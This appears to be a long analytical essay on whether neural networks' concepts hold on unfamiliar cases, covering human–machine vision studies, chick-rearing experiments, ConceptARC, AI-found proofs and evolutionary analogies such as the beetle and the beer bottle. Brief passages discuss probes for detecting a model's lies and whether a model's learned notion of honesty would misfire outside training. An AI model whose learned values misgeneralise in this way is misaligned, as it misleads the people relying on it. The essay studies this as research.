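These checks require labelled examples of the new cases. A developer can produce them for typos or long inputs, but a lie that nobody staged has no label. If a probe fails to flag such a lie, developers cannot tell from its score alone whether the probe missed something in the activations or there was nothing to find.

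## How people, animals and networks compare on unfamiliar cases

Showing an altered input to people is a simple way to check whether it still contains the answer. Researchers have compared people with models on altered inputs for years, mostly using pictures. People used to be clearly better on unfamiliar cases, but recent results are more mixed and depend heavily on what the people and the models had seen before.

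### Distorted images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known image classifiers on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, rotation and noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people did better on the other distortions, often by a wide margin. On very noisy images, one network answered "bottle" almost every time.

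The researchers also trained new networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill did not carry over well to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person. This result is easier to interpret than the first because the researchers knew exactly which distortions the network had seen.

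By 2021, the gap in accuracy had mostly closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images. The best models beat people on most sets, although people again saw each image only briefly. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The strongest models were trained on 14 million to 940 million images, compared with about 1 million for standard ones. Training against adversarial examples did not help in the same way, and rotating images by 90 degrees reduced those networks' accuracy by 50%.

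Two observers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The 2021 study measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network each label 90% of images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 90%, and κ is 0.44. If they share none, they agree on 80%, and κ is −0.11. By this measure, people still made substantially different errors from the models, while most models made errors similar to one another's.

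Blur and noise are common on the web, so they are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best of 58 models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three. Comparing the best of 58 with the best of 19 favours the models, but probably not by enough to explain the wide gaps. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

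The models' errors did not become more like people's in the process. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use cues that people don't, including the background. If so, a model might recognise a fish behind the stickers partly because the visible area is water. This helps when the fish in the test are in water, but relying on the background also causes errors when a cow is on a beach.

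### Unfamiliar to whom?

The main confound in all these comparisons is unequal prior experience. The same image can be out-of-distribution for a network and familiar to a person, or the other way round. Most adults have spent years looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while a network trained on clear photographs has not. A model trained on the web may have seen more digital glitches than any person. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of people's apparent ability to generalise beyond what they have observed to prior knowledge from evolution, experience or both. A higher score on odd images can therefore come from a better way of learning or from more relevant experience.

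*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) answers this objection by arguing that people are very unlikely to have had much exposure to eidolons, a kind of computer-scrambled image, so their success with these must come from something more general than practice. That is fair for the exact distortion, but people have seen objects through frosted glass and rippling water, which may be similar enough to help.

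Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled set of training data, so it is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for them. They instead rank distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy compared with undistorted images, and exclude those on which people can only guess. When they applied this scale to the images from the 2021 study, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mild distortions and less human-like errors on severe ones. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but people still agreed with each other more than with any model.

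This scale makes the comparisons fairer, but it measures difficulty rather than novelty. A dog in a space suit is easy to recognise despite being unfamiliar, and even an ordinary dog is hard to recognise in a photo taken at dusk.

The choice of test images can also decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last step lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for machine-vision algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack. However, they had selected the crops for their effect on people. When other researchers selected crops for their effect on a network, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's.

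The same caution applies to *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a recent test on which people do much better than models. Each image contains a hidden figure, such as an animal drawn in sparse black-and-white patches or a word formed by the shapes in a landscape. Eleven vision–language models found the figure 19% of the time on average, and the best model found it 30% of the time. Seven people found it 66% of the time on a sample of the images. The models could recognise animals in clear pictures, scoring 78% on ordinary animal photographs. But Pu and colleagues had removed images whose hidden figure people could not recognise, without removing those that were too hard for models. The gap is too large to dismiss, although its exact size depends on this screening and on results from only seven people.

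### Chicks and networks with matched experience

Researchers can deal with unequal experience by controlling everything a learner has seen, which is possible with chicks but not with people. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can move around on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can raise them in controlled surroundings as soon as they hatch.

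Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in a chamber where the only objects were virtual ones on two screens. For the first week, each chick saw a single object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one screen, often from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object appeared on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports scores of 79% for the familiar range of views and 69% for eleven new ranges, where chance was 50%. The new views were a real test because turning one of these objects could change its image more than swapping it for the other object did.

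Lee and colleagues then built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving around in it, and trained convolutional networks on these images without labels. The networks did about as well as the chicks, which counts against the common belief that networks always need far more data than animals. The networks may even have had less data than the chicks, since a visual system that takes in ten images a second would collect 864,000 in its first 24 hours. But the networks also trained on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images, which increased the effective amount of data.

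Unlike the chicks, the networks had help from labelled images of both objects. The researchers used these images to train a linear readout, which works like a probe, to turn a network's activations into an answer. When the readout was trained on 10 of the 12 ranges of views, networks from every training method matched or beat the chicks. When it was trained on only one range of each object, networks from the better methods were still comparable to the chicks. The chicks' scores may also understate what they recognised, since a chick can recognise its own object and still wander over to the other one.

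The networks may have succeeded because convolution builds in useful assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* by using vision transformers, which start with much weaker assumptions of this kind. They also replaced the artificial copies with a signal available to chicks, by training the network to give similar activations to images that arrive within 300 milliseconds of each other, since such images usually show the same thing.

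These transformers also matched or beat the chicks, at least when the readout had seen 11 of the 12 ranges of views. Their accuracy improved as the number of training images rose to 80,000, equivalent to about 2.2 hours of looking at ten images a second. So neither convolution nor artificial copies were necessary. The chicks still had whatever evolution had given them, so the match in experience is incomplete. The test is also narrow, because it shows that a network can learn to recognise one object from new angles with little data, but a concept such as "animal" has to cover objects that look nothing like those in the training data.

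### Teaching a network which things people group together

Another approach is to train the network on human judgements, accepting that its experience differs from people's. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a *Nature* study by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The study used the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish, but most of the vision models picked the cat, apparently because they relied on background colour and texture.

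A model's choice of the odd one out depends on how similar its activations are for each pair of images. Suppose the similarity is 0.7 for the fox and the starfish, 0.6 for the fox and the cat, and 0.4 for the starfish and the cat. The fox and the starfish are the most similar pair, so the cat is the odd one out. If training raises the similarity of the fox and the cat to 0.8, the starfish becomes the odd one out.

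Psychologists had already collected millions of human judgements of this kind, but only for a few thousand images, and large models trained directly on so few images quickly overfit and lost earlier skills. The researchers got around this in three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model and trained a small extra component on top of it to reproduce the human judgements.
2. They used the combined model to make millions of new odd-one-out choices about a million other images.
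3. They fine-tuned other models on these choices.

The adjusted models matched people's judgements substantially more often, including on a newly collected set. They also improved at two things they hadn't been trained for. They learned new categories from a single image more accurately, and they did better when the type of image changed between training and testing. Lampinen and Greff also report that the models were less certain on questions that took people longer to answer.

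This is some of the best evidence that more human-like concepts can also be more reliable. It fits the cow example, since a model that groups animals by what they are depends less on the background. But the benefit may come mostly from sorting images into broad categories such as animals and food, in which case training on ordinary category labels might have had much the same effect. The judgements in the second step also came from a model imitating people, and on very strange images its choices could be quite different from theirs.

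Human performance on such tasks also varies a lot depending on who is tested. In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma used an odd-one-out test of 43 geometric concepts, such as parallel lines and symmetry, with six images per question.

| Group or model | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 17% |
| ALIGN, trained on 700 million captioned images | 24% |
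| Western children aged 3 to 6 | 38% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images | 49% |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65% |
| Western adults | 85% |

The Mundurucu are an indigenous Amazonian people, and those in the study had little or no formal schooling. The gap between them and the Western adults is 20 points, and schooling is a plausible explanation for part of it. That gap is larger than the one between the best network and either the children or the Mundurucu. The best network beat the children by only about five questions, which isn't strong evidence that it is better at geometry. DINOv2 and the other vision transformer did well and poorly on the same types of concept as the children, with correlations above 0.9 across seven types, and this is more informative than the small lead.

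### Right answers from unintended rules

Accuracy alone can't show which concept a solver used. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC's 480 puzzles to three AI models, asked them to state the rule as well as the answer, and compared the stated rules with those that people had given in an earlier study.

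| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. Both rules fitted all the examples, but Gemini's gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The cow pictures also fitted more than one rule.

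Some of the difference probably comes from the form of the puzzles. People saw coloured images, while the models in the table received grids of numbers, so only the models could build a rule on colour codes. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could be smaller than the table suggests.

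The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as images. o3's accuracy fell to 29%, even with the help of computer code. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule but failed to produce the right grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% and answered only 6% correctly. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overstate how human-like they were on text and understate how well they could abstract on images.

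These models date from 2025, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, avoided this by generating 1,600 new puzzles for the same concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best publicly downloadable model they tested, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

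In about 70% of the puzzles, the model could apply some version of the rule, but not reliably. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since the models collectively solved all ten grids in at least 69% of them. Part of the problem is the small number of examples. A much smaller network trained only on these puzzles solved 18% of the test grids after seeing three examples of each puzzle, and 77% after seeing 24. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on the new puzzles, so it is not known how consistent people would be.

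The researchers also looked at the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples. Activations for two puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer to each other than to those for a puzzle with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64%. The model seems to have general concepts of operations that apply across quite different puzzles, though they don't exactly match the puzzle designers' concepts. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this structure to solve the puzzles.

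### Proofs of problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions to memorise, which removes one of the main worries about benchmarks. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove the same without any outside force, as Terence Tao described that month. Computers can check both proofs line by line.

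Even here, the model's prior experience is disputed. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

With a proof checker, an AI system can find a correct proof even if its concepts usually lead it to incorrect ones. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Among 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Without the checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

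But search and checking alone can't explain the result. A proof that required 40 choices, with ten plausible options each, would have 10⁴⁰ possible routes. If 10,000 agents each tried a million routes a second for 88 hours, they would cover about 3 × 10¹⁵, a negligible fraction. A checker can reject invalid steps, but a valid step may still not lead to a proof. The models must therefore have been far better than chance at choosing useful steps on a problem for which they had no worked solution. This is strong evidence that some of their mathematical concepts carry over to new problems.

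The systems also did more than repeat accepted views. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. In November 2026, Andreas Maier described how OpenAI's AI-generated proof showed it to be exactly 9/4.

The concepts inside the model are much harder to infer from a finished proof. A single concept of a smooth flow could have guided the search, but so could many overlapping rules, with the checker catching the cases where they failed. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the model itself.

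Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because its concepts have exact definitions. A theorem about smooth functions applies even to a smooth function nobody has considered, and new proofs mostly combine such concepts in new ways. "Cow" and "deception" have no definition that settles every new case, and many of their uses have no equivalent of a proof checker. Solving one test grid out of ten would be good enough for a system that can make many attempts and have them checked, but a hospital that uses a diagnostic model on an unusual patient usually has to act before anyone can check the answer.

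## Where the comparison with evolved minds fails

People use concepts far outside the conditions their species evolved in. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people can now work out what stars are made of. People also eat too much sugar, though a taste for it helped their ancestors when it was scarce. Researchers have used both facts to predict how reliable the concepts of trained networks will be in unfamiliar cases.

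### Two arguments from evolution

The optimistic argument can be called the argument from reach:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds through survival and reproduction in ancestral surroundings.
2. Those minds came to form concepts that work for atoms and galaxies, which had no bearing on anyone's survival at the time.
3. Training shapes networks in much the same way as selection shaped minds.
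4. So a network's concepts may also work far beyond its training data.

The pessimistic argument, from misfires, starts in the same place:

1. Natural selection gave animals responses to cues that indicated food, mates or danger in ancestral surroundings.
2. In new surroundings, the cues can appear without the things they used to indicate, and the animals still respond.
3. Training shapes networks in much the same way as selection shaped these responses.
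4. So a network's concepts will also misfire on cases unlike its training data.

The factual premises of the two arguments are compatible, since the same species can do physics and overeat. Neither argument shows how often concepts hold or fail, and both depend on the third premise.

The argument from reach is also weak because it rests on a single species. In *The Standard Analogy*, an online dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist remarks that human evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. Millions of other species went through natural selection and none of them does physics. The human case shows that such reach is possible but does not show that it is likely.

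### The beetle and the beer bottle

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones, usually because people have changed their environment. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus that triggers a stronger response than the natural one does.

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fell into this kind of trap. In *Perception Deception*, the science writer Michael Shermer describes the females as large, shiny, brown and dimpled. The short Australian beer bottles known as stubbies have the same features. Males mount discarded bottles and stay there until heat, hunger or ants kill them. If a male also prefers a bottle to a real female, the bottle is a supernormal stimulus. Shermer also writes that the species came close to extinction, but watching males on bottles could not establish that.

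Until brown glass bottles appeared in the Australian bush, male beetles could identify females almost perfectly by looking for something large, brown, shiny and dimpled. This rule is the same kind of shortcut as a network's reliance on grass to recognise cows. The beetle's mistake is hard to correct from experience, because a male that dies on a bottle learns nothing and leaves no offspring.

Contraception is the more famous example, but it is less useful for studying how concepts fail. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether readers would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would, so people evidently don't value genetic fitness for its own sake. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that human intelligence has nevertheless increased human fitness enormously. Both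 can be right, since the first is about what people want and the second is about how many people there are. Either way, people who use contraception know exactly what it does, so they are not misclassifying anything when they satisfy a desire without its usual result.

### Does selection make concepts accurate at all?

The argument from reach is stronger if selection tends to produce accurate concepts. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks it does not. *The interface theory of perception*, which he wrote with two colleagues, compares perception to a computer desktop. A folder icon is useful even though nothing in the machine looks like a folder, and the files inside it may be scattered across the disk. Hoffman thinks that objects, and even space and time, may be icons of this kind.

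The main formal support is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017). The paper's worked example has three foods and two sensations, which can be thought of as smells.

| Food | How common it is | Chance that it gives smell A | Chance that it gives smell B | Value to the animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
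| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

An animal must choose between something with smell A and something with smell B. One type of animal, called "Truth", works out the likeliest food for each smell and ignores the others. Smell A most likely means food 2, worth 4, and smell B most likely means food 3, worth 3, so this animal chooses A. The other type, "Fitness-only", averages over all the foods that could have produced each smell:

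average value of A = (1 · 20 + 9 · 4 + 3 · 3) / 13 = 5

average value of B = (3 · 20 + 3 · 4 + 9 · 3) / 15 = 6.6

It chooses B and does better, because B is more likely to be the rare but excellent food 1. In a long competition, its descendants replace those of the "Truth" animal.

Prakash and colleagues generalise this to any number *n* of sensations. They calculate that, over all possible values and frequencies, "Fitness-only" strictly dominates with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 80% for 11 sensations and 98% for 101. These figures look too high because the proof treats the two animals' favourite sensations as if they were paired at random. Both animals use the same values and probabilities, so their favourites should match more often than that. The weaker claim, that picking the most likely state never gives a higher average payoff than averaging over all states, still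 holds.

But this is a strange sense of "truth". To calculate 6.6, the winning animal needs to know how likely each food is given the smell. The losing animal starts with the same information and discards most of it. When deciding how to act, a careful scientist would also take a less likely hypothesis into account if it had much higher stakes, and nobody would conclude that the scientist had stopped caring about the truth.

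Hoffman's side can reply that selection could build in the two averages, 5 and 6.6, so the animal wouldn't need to keep the probabilities or represent the foods. That works only as long as the values stay the same. Suppose the animal has eaten so much of food 1 that more of it is worth nothing. The average for A falls to about 3.5 and the average for B to 2.6. An animal that has only the original averages will keep choosing B, but one that knows which foods go with which smells can work out that A is now better. Prakash and colleagues extend their theorem to changing values, but they assume that the animal knows the current values and can recalculate.

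### Many goals and one set of senses

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of objection into a simulation in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same when laying eggs, since the eggs would hatch in neither. But if the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog has to tell those pools apart. If the frog cannot switch to different senses when it gets hungry, it needs senses that work for both goals.

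In the simulations, a resource came in 11 quantities, and each agent saw every quantity as either red or green. The agents chose between quantities under one or more payoff functions, then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. An agent always knew which payoff function applied but could not change which quantities looked red. Berke and colleagues counted an agent's perception as accurate if one colour covered all the lower quantities and the other covered all the higher ones. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition.

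Accurate perception became the most common type in 8% of the simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

This is a good answer to the claim that selection generally eliminates accurate perception, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that perception stays fixed when goals change, which psychologists still dispute. The second is that neighbouring quantities usually have similar payoffs, which was true here because the payoffs came from smooth curves. The true order of the quantities was therefore built into the tasks. If payoffs had varied randomly from one quantity to the next, there would have been no reason to group neighbours together. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about hidden variables had a similar condition, since networks recovered the true variables only if the tasks tended to be simple in terms of them.

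Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical account that covers both Hoffman's result and Berke's. In his model, a fixed set of senses has to serve a range of tasks, and the best senses keep exactly those distinctions that make a difference to some task. He calls this ecological veridicality. If the senses merge two states of the world, with frequencies *p* and *q*, the average squared error in judging their payoffs rises by

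cost = *pq*σ² / (*p* + *q*),

where σ² is the average squared difference between the two states' payoffs across tasks.

The formula gives a simple explanation of the beetle's mistake. Suppose that females make up a tenth of the objects a male meets and that σ² is 1. If another object makes up 1% of what he meets, the loss from mistaking it for a female is about 0.009. If it is one object in a million, the loss is about 0.000001. For a bottle that doesn't exist yet, the loss is zero, so the male's ancestors were under no pressure to tell it from a female.

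Dalla Riva's results about which senses are best apply to any process that minimises this error, including gradient descent, but his proof that a population evolves those senses applies only to natural selection. He also found that the average error is a poor guide to how accurate the senses are. Across his simulated sets of tasks, the proportion of agents with fully accurate senses ranged from 0% to 63%, while the average error hardly differed, because many of the missing distinctions seldom mattered. A developer faces the same difficulty when a model's average score is high and its failures are all in rare cases.

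Other replies to Hoffman support a similar conclusion. Dalla Riva credits the psychologist Barton Anderson with the point that an animal cannot tell whether it needs more or less salt if it senses only how good its salt level is. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that partly accurate perception wins once the model allows the environment to change. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, presents a family of counterexamples in which pursuing usefulness leads to accurate representations. A commentary in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* series objects that being unable to see X-rays is a limitation, not an error, and that instruments partly overcome it.

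After this debate, both arguments from evolution still hold, but in a weaker form. Selection can produce accurate concepts, but only where many of an animal's tasks require them. Whether such a concept works in new surroundings depends on whether the old tasks already required the distinctions that the new cases need. For example, counting is useful for berries, enemies and days, so it is not very surprising that it also works for electrons.

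### A genome builds a learner

The human genome helps build a brain that may learn the concept of an electron, but the genome doesn't contain that concept itself. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the size of the genome at about 750 megabytes. That is three billion DNA letters at two bits each, and much of it is repetitive. The full wiring of a human brain would take far more space to write down, so genes can give only general rules for growing it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

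Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it sets every weight directly. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. That ratio overstates the difference in information, since many of the weights may be redundant.

The difference weakens the argument from reach. People evolved an ability to learn, and they used it to learn physics from observations of new cases, such as galaxies, rather than inheriting concepts that happened to work there. They also had to give up some of the concepts they started with, such as the idea that a moving cart needs a constant push to keep going. A network whose weights no longer change has to deal with a new case using the concepts it already has, or whatever it can work out from its input. So the history of physics is better evidence about networks that continue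 to learn than about networks whose weights are fixed.

The argument from misfires also has problems. An insect's genes have to build a detector for females from a few cues, whereas a network can represent much finer distinctions. And modern people learned their concepts while growing up in the modern world, not in ancestral surroundings. Comparing their behaviour with that of their ancestors therefore compares learners with similar genes and different experience, which is unlike testing one trained network on two sets of cases.

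Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and think it makes matters worse. They argue that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, because a genome can hold so little information. For example, our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but genes could not encode complete instructions for faking it, so the simplest solution was often to build people who really were good friends. A model trained by gradient descent can hold an enormous number of conversational patterns, so there is less pressure to find such a simple solution.

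Llama's 126 layers each perform about four operations in sequence, so the model can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces the next token. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this limit as a possible explanation of why language models seemed shallow in 2024. Their "wild guess" is that the model is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap a lot. In August 2025 they noted that newer models seemed less shallow. A model can take more steps by using its own output as notes, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show how far such systems can get.

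Their point about simplicity is plausible, and it fits the account by Marty and colleagues, in which a network with plenty of data can learn an elaborate rule that works only in the training environments. But a bottleneck favours simple rules whether or not they are right. The beetle's rule for finding females was passed on through a genome, and "large, brown, shiny and dimpled" is about as simple as such a rule can be.

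### Learning that dies with the learner

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.3 billion adjustments, after which natural selection makes one small change to the frequency of genes in the population. People preserve some of what they learn through culture, by teaching their children and writing things down.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities like the one people made when they began to build civilisations. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises his argument, human abilities took off because culture stopped billions of lifetimes of learning from going to waste. AI developers do not keep wiping a network's weights during training, so training is more like one continuous lifetime, and there is no comparable amount of wasted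 learning that a simple trick could recover.

Pope was writing about the speed of progress, but his point also matters for the argument from reach. Human brains probably changed little between the last people who knew no astronomy and the first who predicted an eclipse, but the information available to each new learner grew as people built instruments, kept records and corrected one another. Human concepts may therefore owe much of their reach to a growing supply of data, which a network lacks if developers leave it alone after training.

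A network learns from a written record of what people have discovered, which no early human had. This gives it an impressive knowledge of physics, but that knowledge is poor evidence that its concepts are reliable outside the training distribution, because the physics was in the training data.

Culture also weakens the argument from misfires, but only for learners that have it. People can warn each other about sugar, and a developer who finds a misfire can add it to the next round of training, whereas a beetle that survives an encounter with a bottle cannot warn other beetles. Warnings and retraining help only after someone has noticed the problem, which may be too late for the first few cases.

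### Acting on the world and predicting records of it

Because animals act, they can find out which things cause others and which merely occur together. An animal that grabs at a reflection, for example, gets nothing to eat. In pretraining, a language model mostly predicts text that people have already written, and its predictions do not affect the text that follows. If human concepts work well in unfamiliar situations because people tested them by acting, there is reason to expect less reliable concepts from a model trained only on text about the results.

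This objection to the argument from reach is weaker than it used to be, because models now also act during reinforcement learning, and much of the text they read describes experiments that people carried out. Acting also isn't necessary for every kind of concept. Networks trained only on images from a virtual chick chamber recognised objects from new angles about as well as real chicks did. The objection matters most for concepts of cause and effect.

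Natural selection depends only on how many offspring an organism leaves, which provides just a handful of bits of information per generation. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* uses this against the argument from misfires. If reproductive success is the only feedback, evolution favors whatever drives happened to lead to it. AI developers can instead specify billions of inputs together with the outputs they want, and this dense supervision leaves much less room for strange solutions.

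That holds only for cases like the training data, since the network learned to rely on grass even though every cow picture was labeled correctly. Dense supervision weakens the argument from misfires only to the extent that developers use it to cover a wider range of cases. This is an advantage over evolution, which could not select for how beetles respond to bottles before beetles encountered them.

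### Concepts that were available from the start

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not aim people's motives directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had a concept of it until quite recently. Language models, by contrast, need to learn early on what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness" in order to predict human text, so these concepts are available while later training shapes the models' motives.

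This weakens the argument from misfires where it relies on contraception. But early people understood what children and grandchildren were, and having many grandchildren is much closer to genetic fitness than enjoying sugar is. Selection still didn't make everyone focus single-mindedly on having a large family, so the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. Carlsmith himself accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

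The difference is also little evidence about whether AI systems would make the beetle's kind of mistake. Even if a model has learned "honesty" from human writing and applies it much as people do to the situations people write about, this would not show how it applies the concept elsewhere. Carlsmith mentions as further evidence that researchers often find concepts inside AI models that people can recognise, but he warns of serious selection effects, since researchers mostly look for concepts they already have words for and are more likely to notice them.

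### What its defenders keep of the comparison

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that both brains and artificial networks work by fitting an enormous number of adjustable connections to an enormous number of examples. This comparison does not require a genome to resemble a set of weights. On their account, neither brains nor networks have to discover the simple rules behind the data. If the examples are dense and varied enough, most new cases fall between familiar ones, and interpolating between them is enough.

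If this is right, it restores the third premise of both arguments in a different form, but it does little to help the argument from reach. The account predicts that brains and networks will both do well between their examples and badly far from them. People would then seem to generalise better mainly because ordinary life supplies such a broad range of examples. The account has more difficulty explaining physics, where people found simple rules and used them to predict things nobody had observed.

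Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, restates the analogy to avoid the objections about how evolution works. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* reports, he replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the initial conditions for humanity and then stays away for 100,000 years. Ev could have understood genetics perfectly and still been surprised on returning, because people had kept learning and changing their surroundings.

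The restated analogy depends mainly on the designer's absence and doesn't need a bottleneck, a generation of deaths or a missing concept. A developer who trains a model, tests it and corrects it every few months is not much like Ev. The comparison better fits a system that keeps learning on its own for long periods, and in that case it supports both of the original arguments. Such a system might learn concepts that reach well beyond its first training, and its designer would have had no chance to check them.

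The pessimist in The Standard Analogy defends the more basic claim that getting the results one selected for does not determine what is inside the system that produces them. This is true, but the comparison with evolution isn't needed to establish it. The two-input cow network does so in a few lines of algebra and leaves much less to dispute. Evolution is evidence that the problem also arises in large and capable systems, though the tests on trained networks now show that more directly.

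### Breeding, growing up and reading a prompt

Critics of the evolutionary comparison have proposed alternatives. Each compares training to a different process, and so suggests a different account of how a network behaves on new cases.

| Comparison | What corresponds to training | What corresponds to a new case | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective breeding | Breeders choose which animals reproduce | The animal lives somewhere new | Breeders can only choose among existing variants, while gradient descent corrects each weight |
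| Learning within a lifetime | A person grows up | An adult travels abroad | The adult keeps learning, while most networks' weights stay fixed after training |
| Evolution, then learning from context | A species evolves | An individual learns | Weights can hold far more than a genome |

Selective breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection because somebody chooses both the trait and the environment, as AI developers do. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that people successfully bred dogs to be loyal. The pessimist replies with cases where breeding had unintended results. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of restraining their breeding. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

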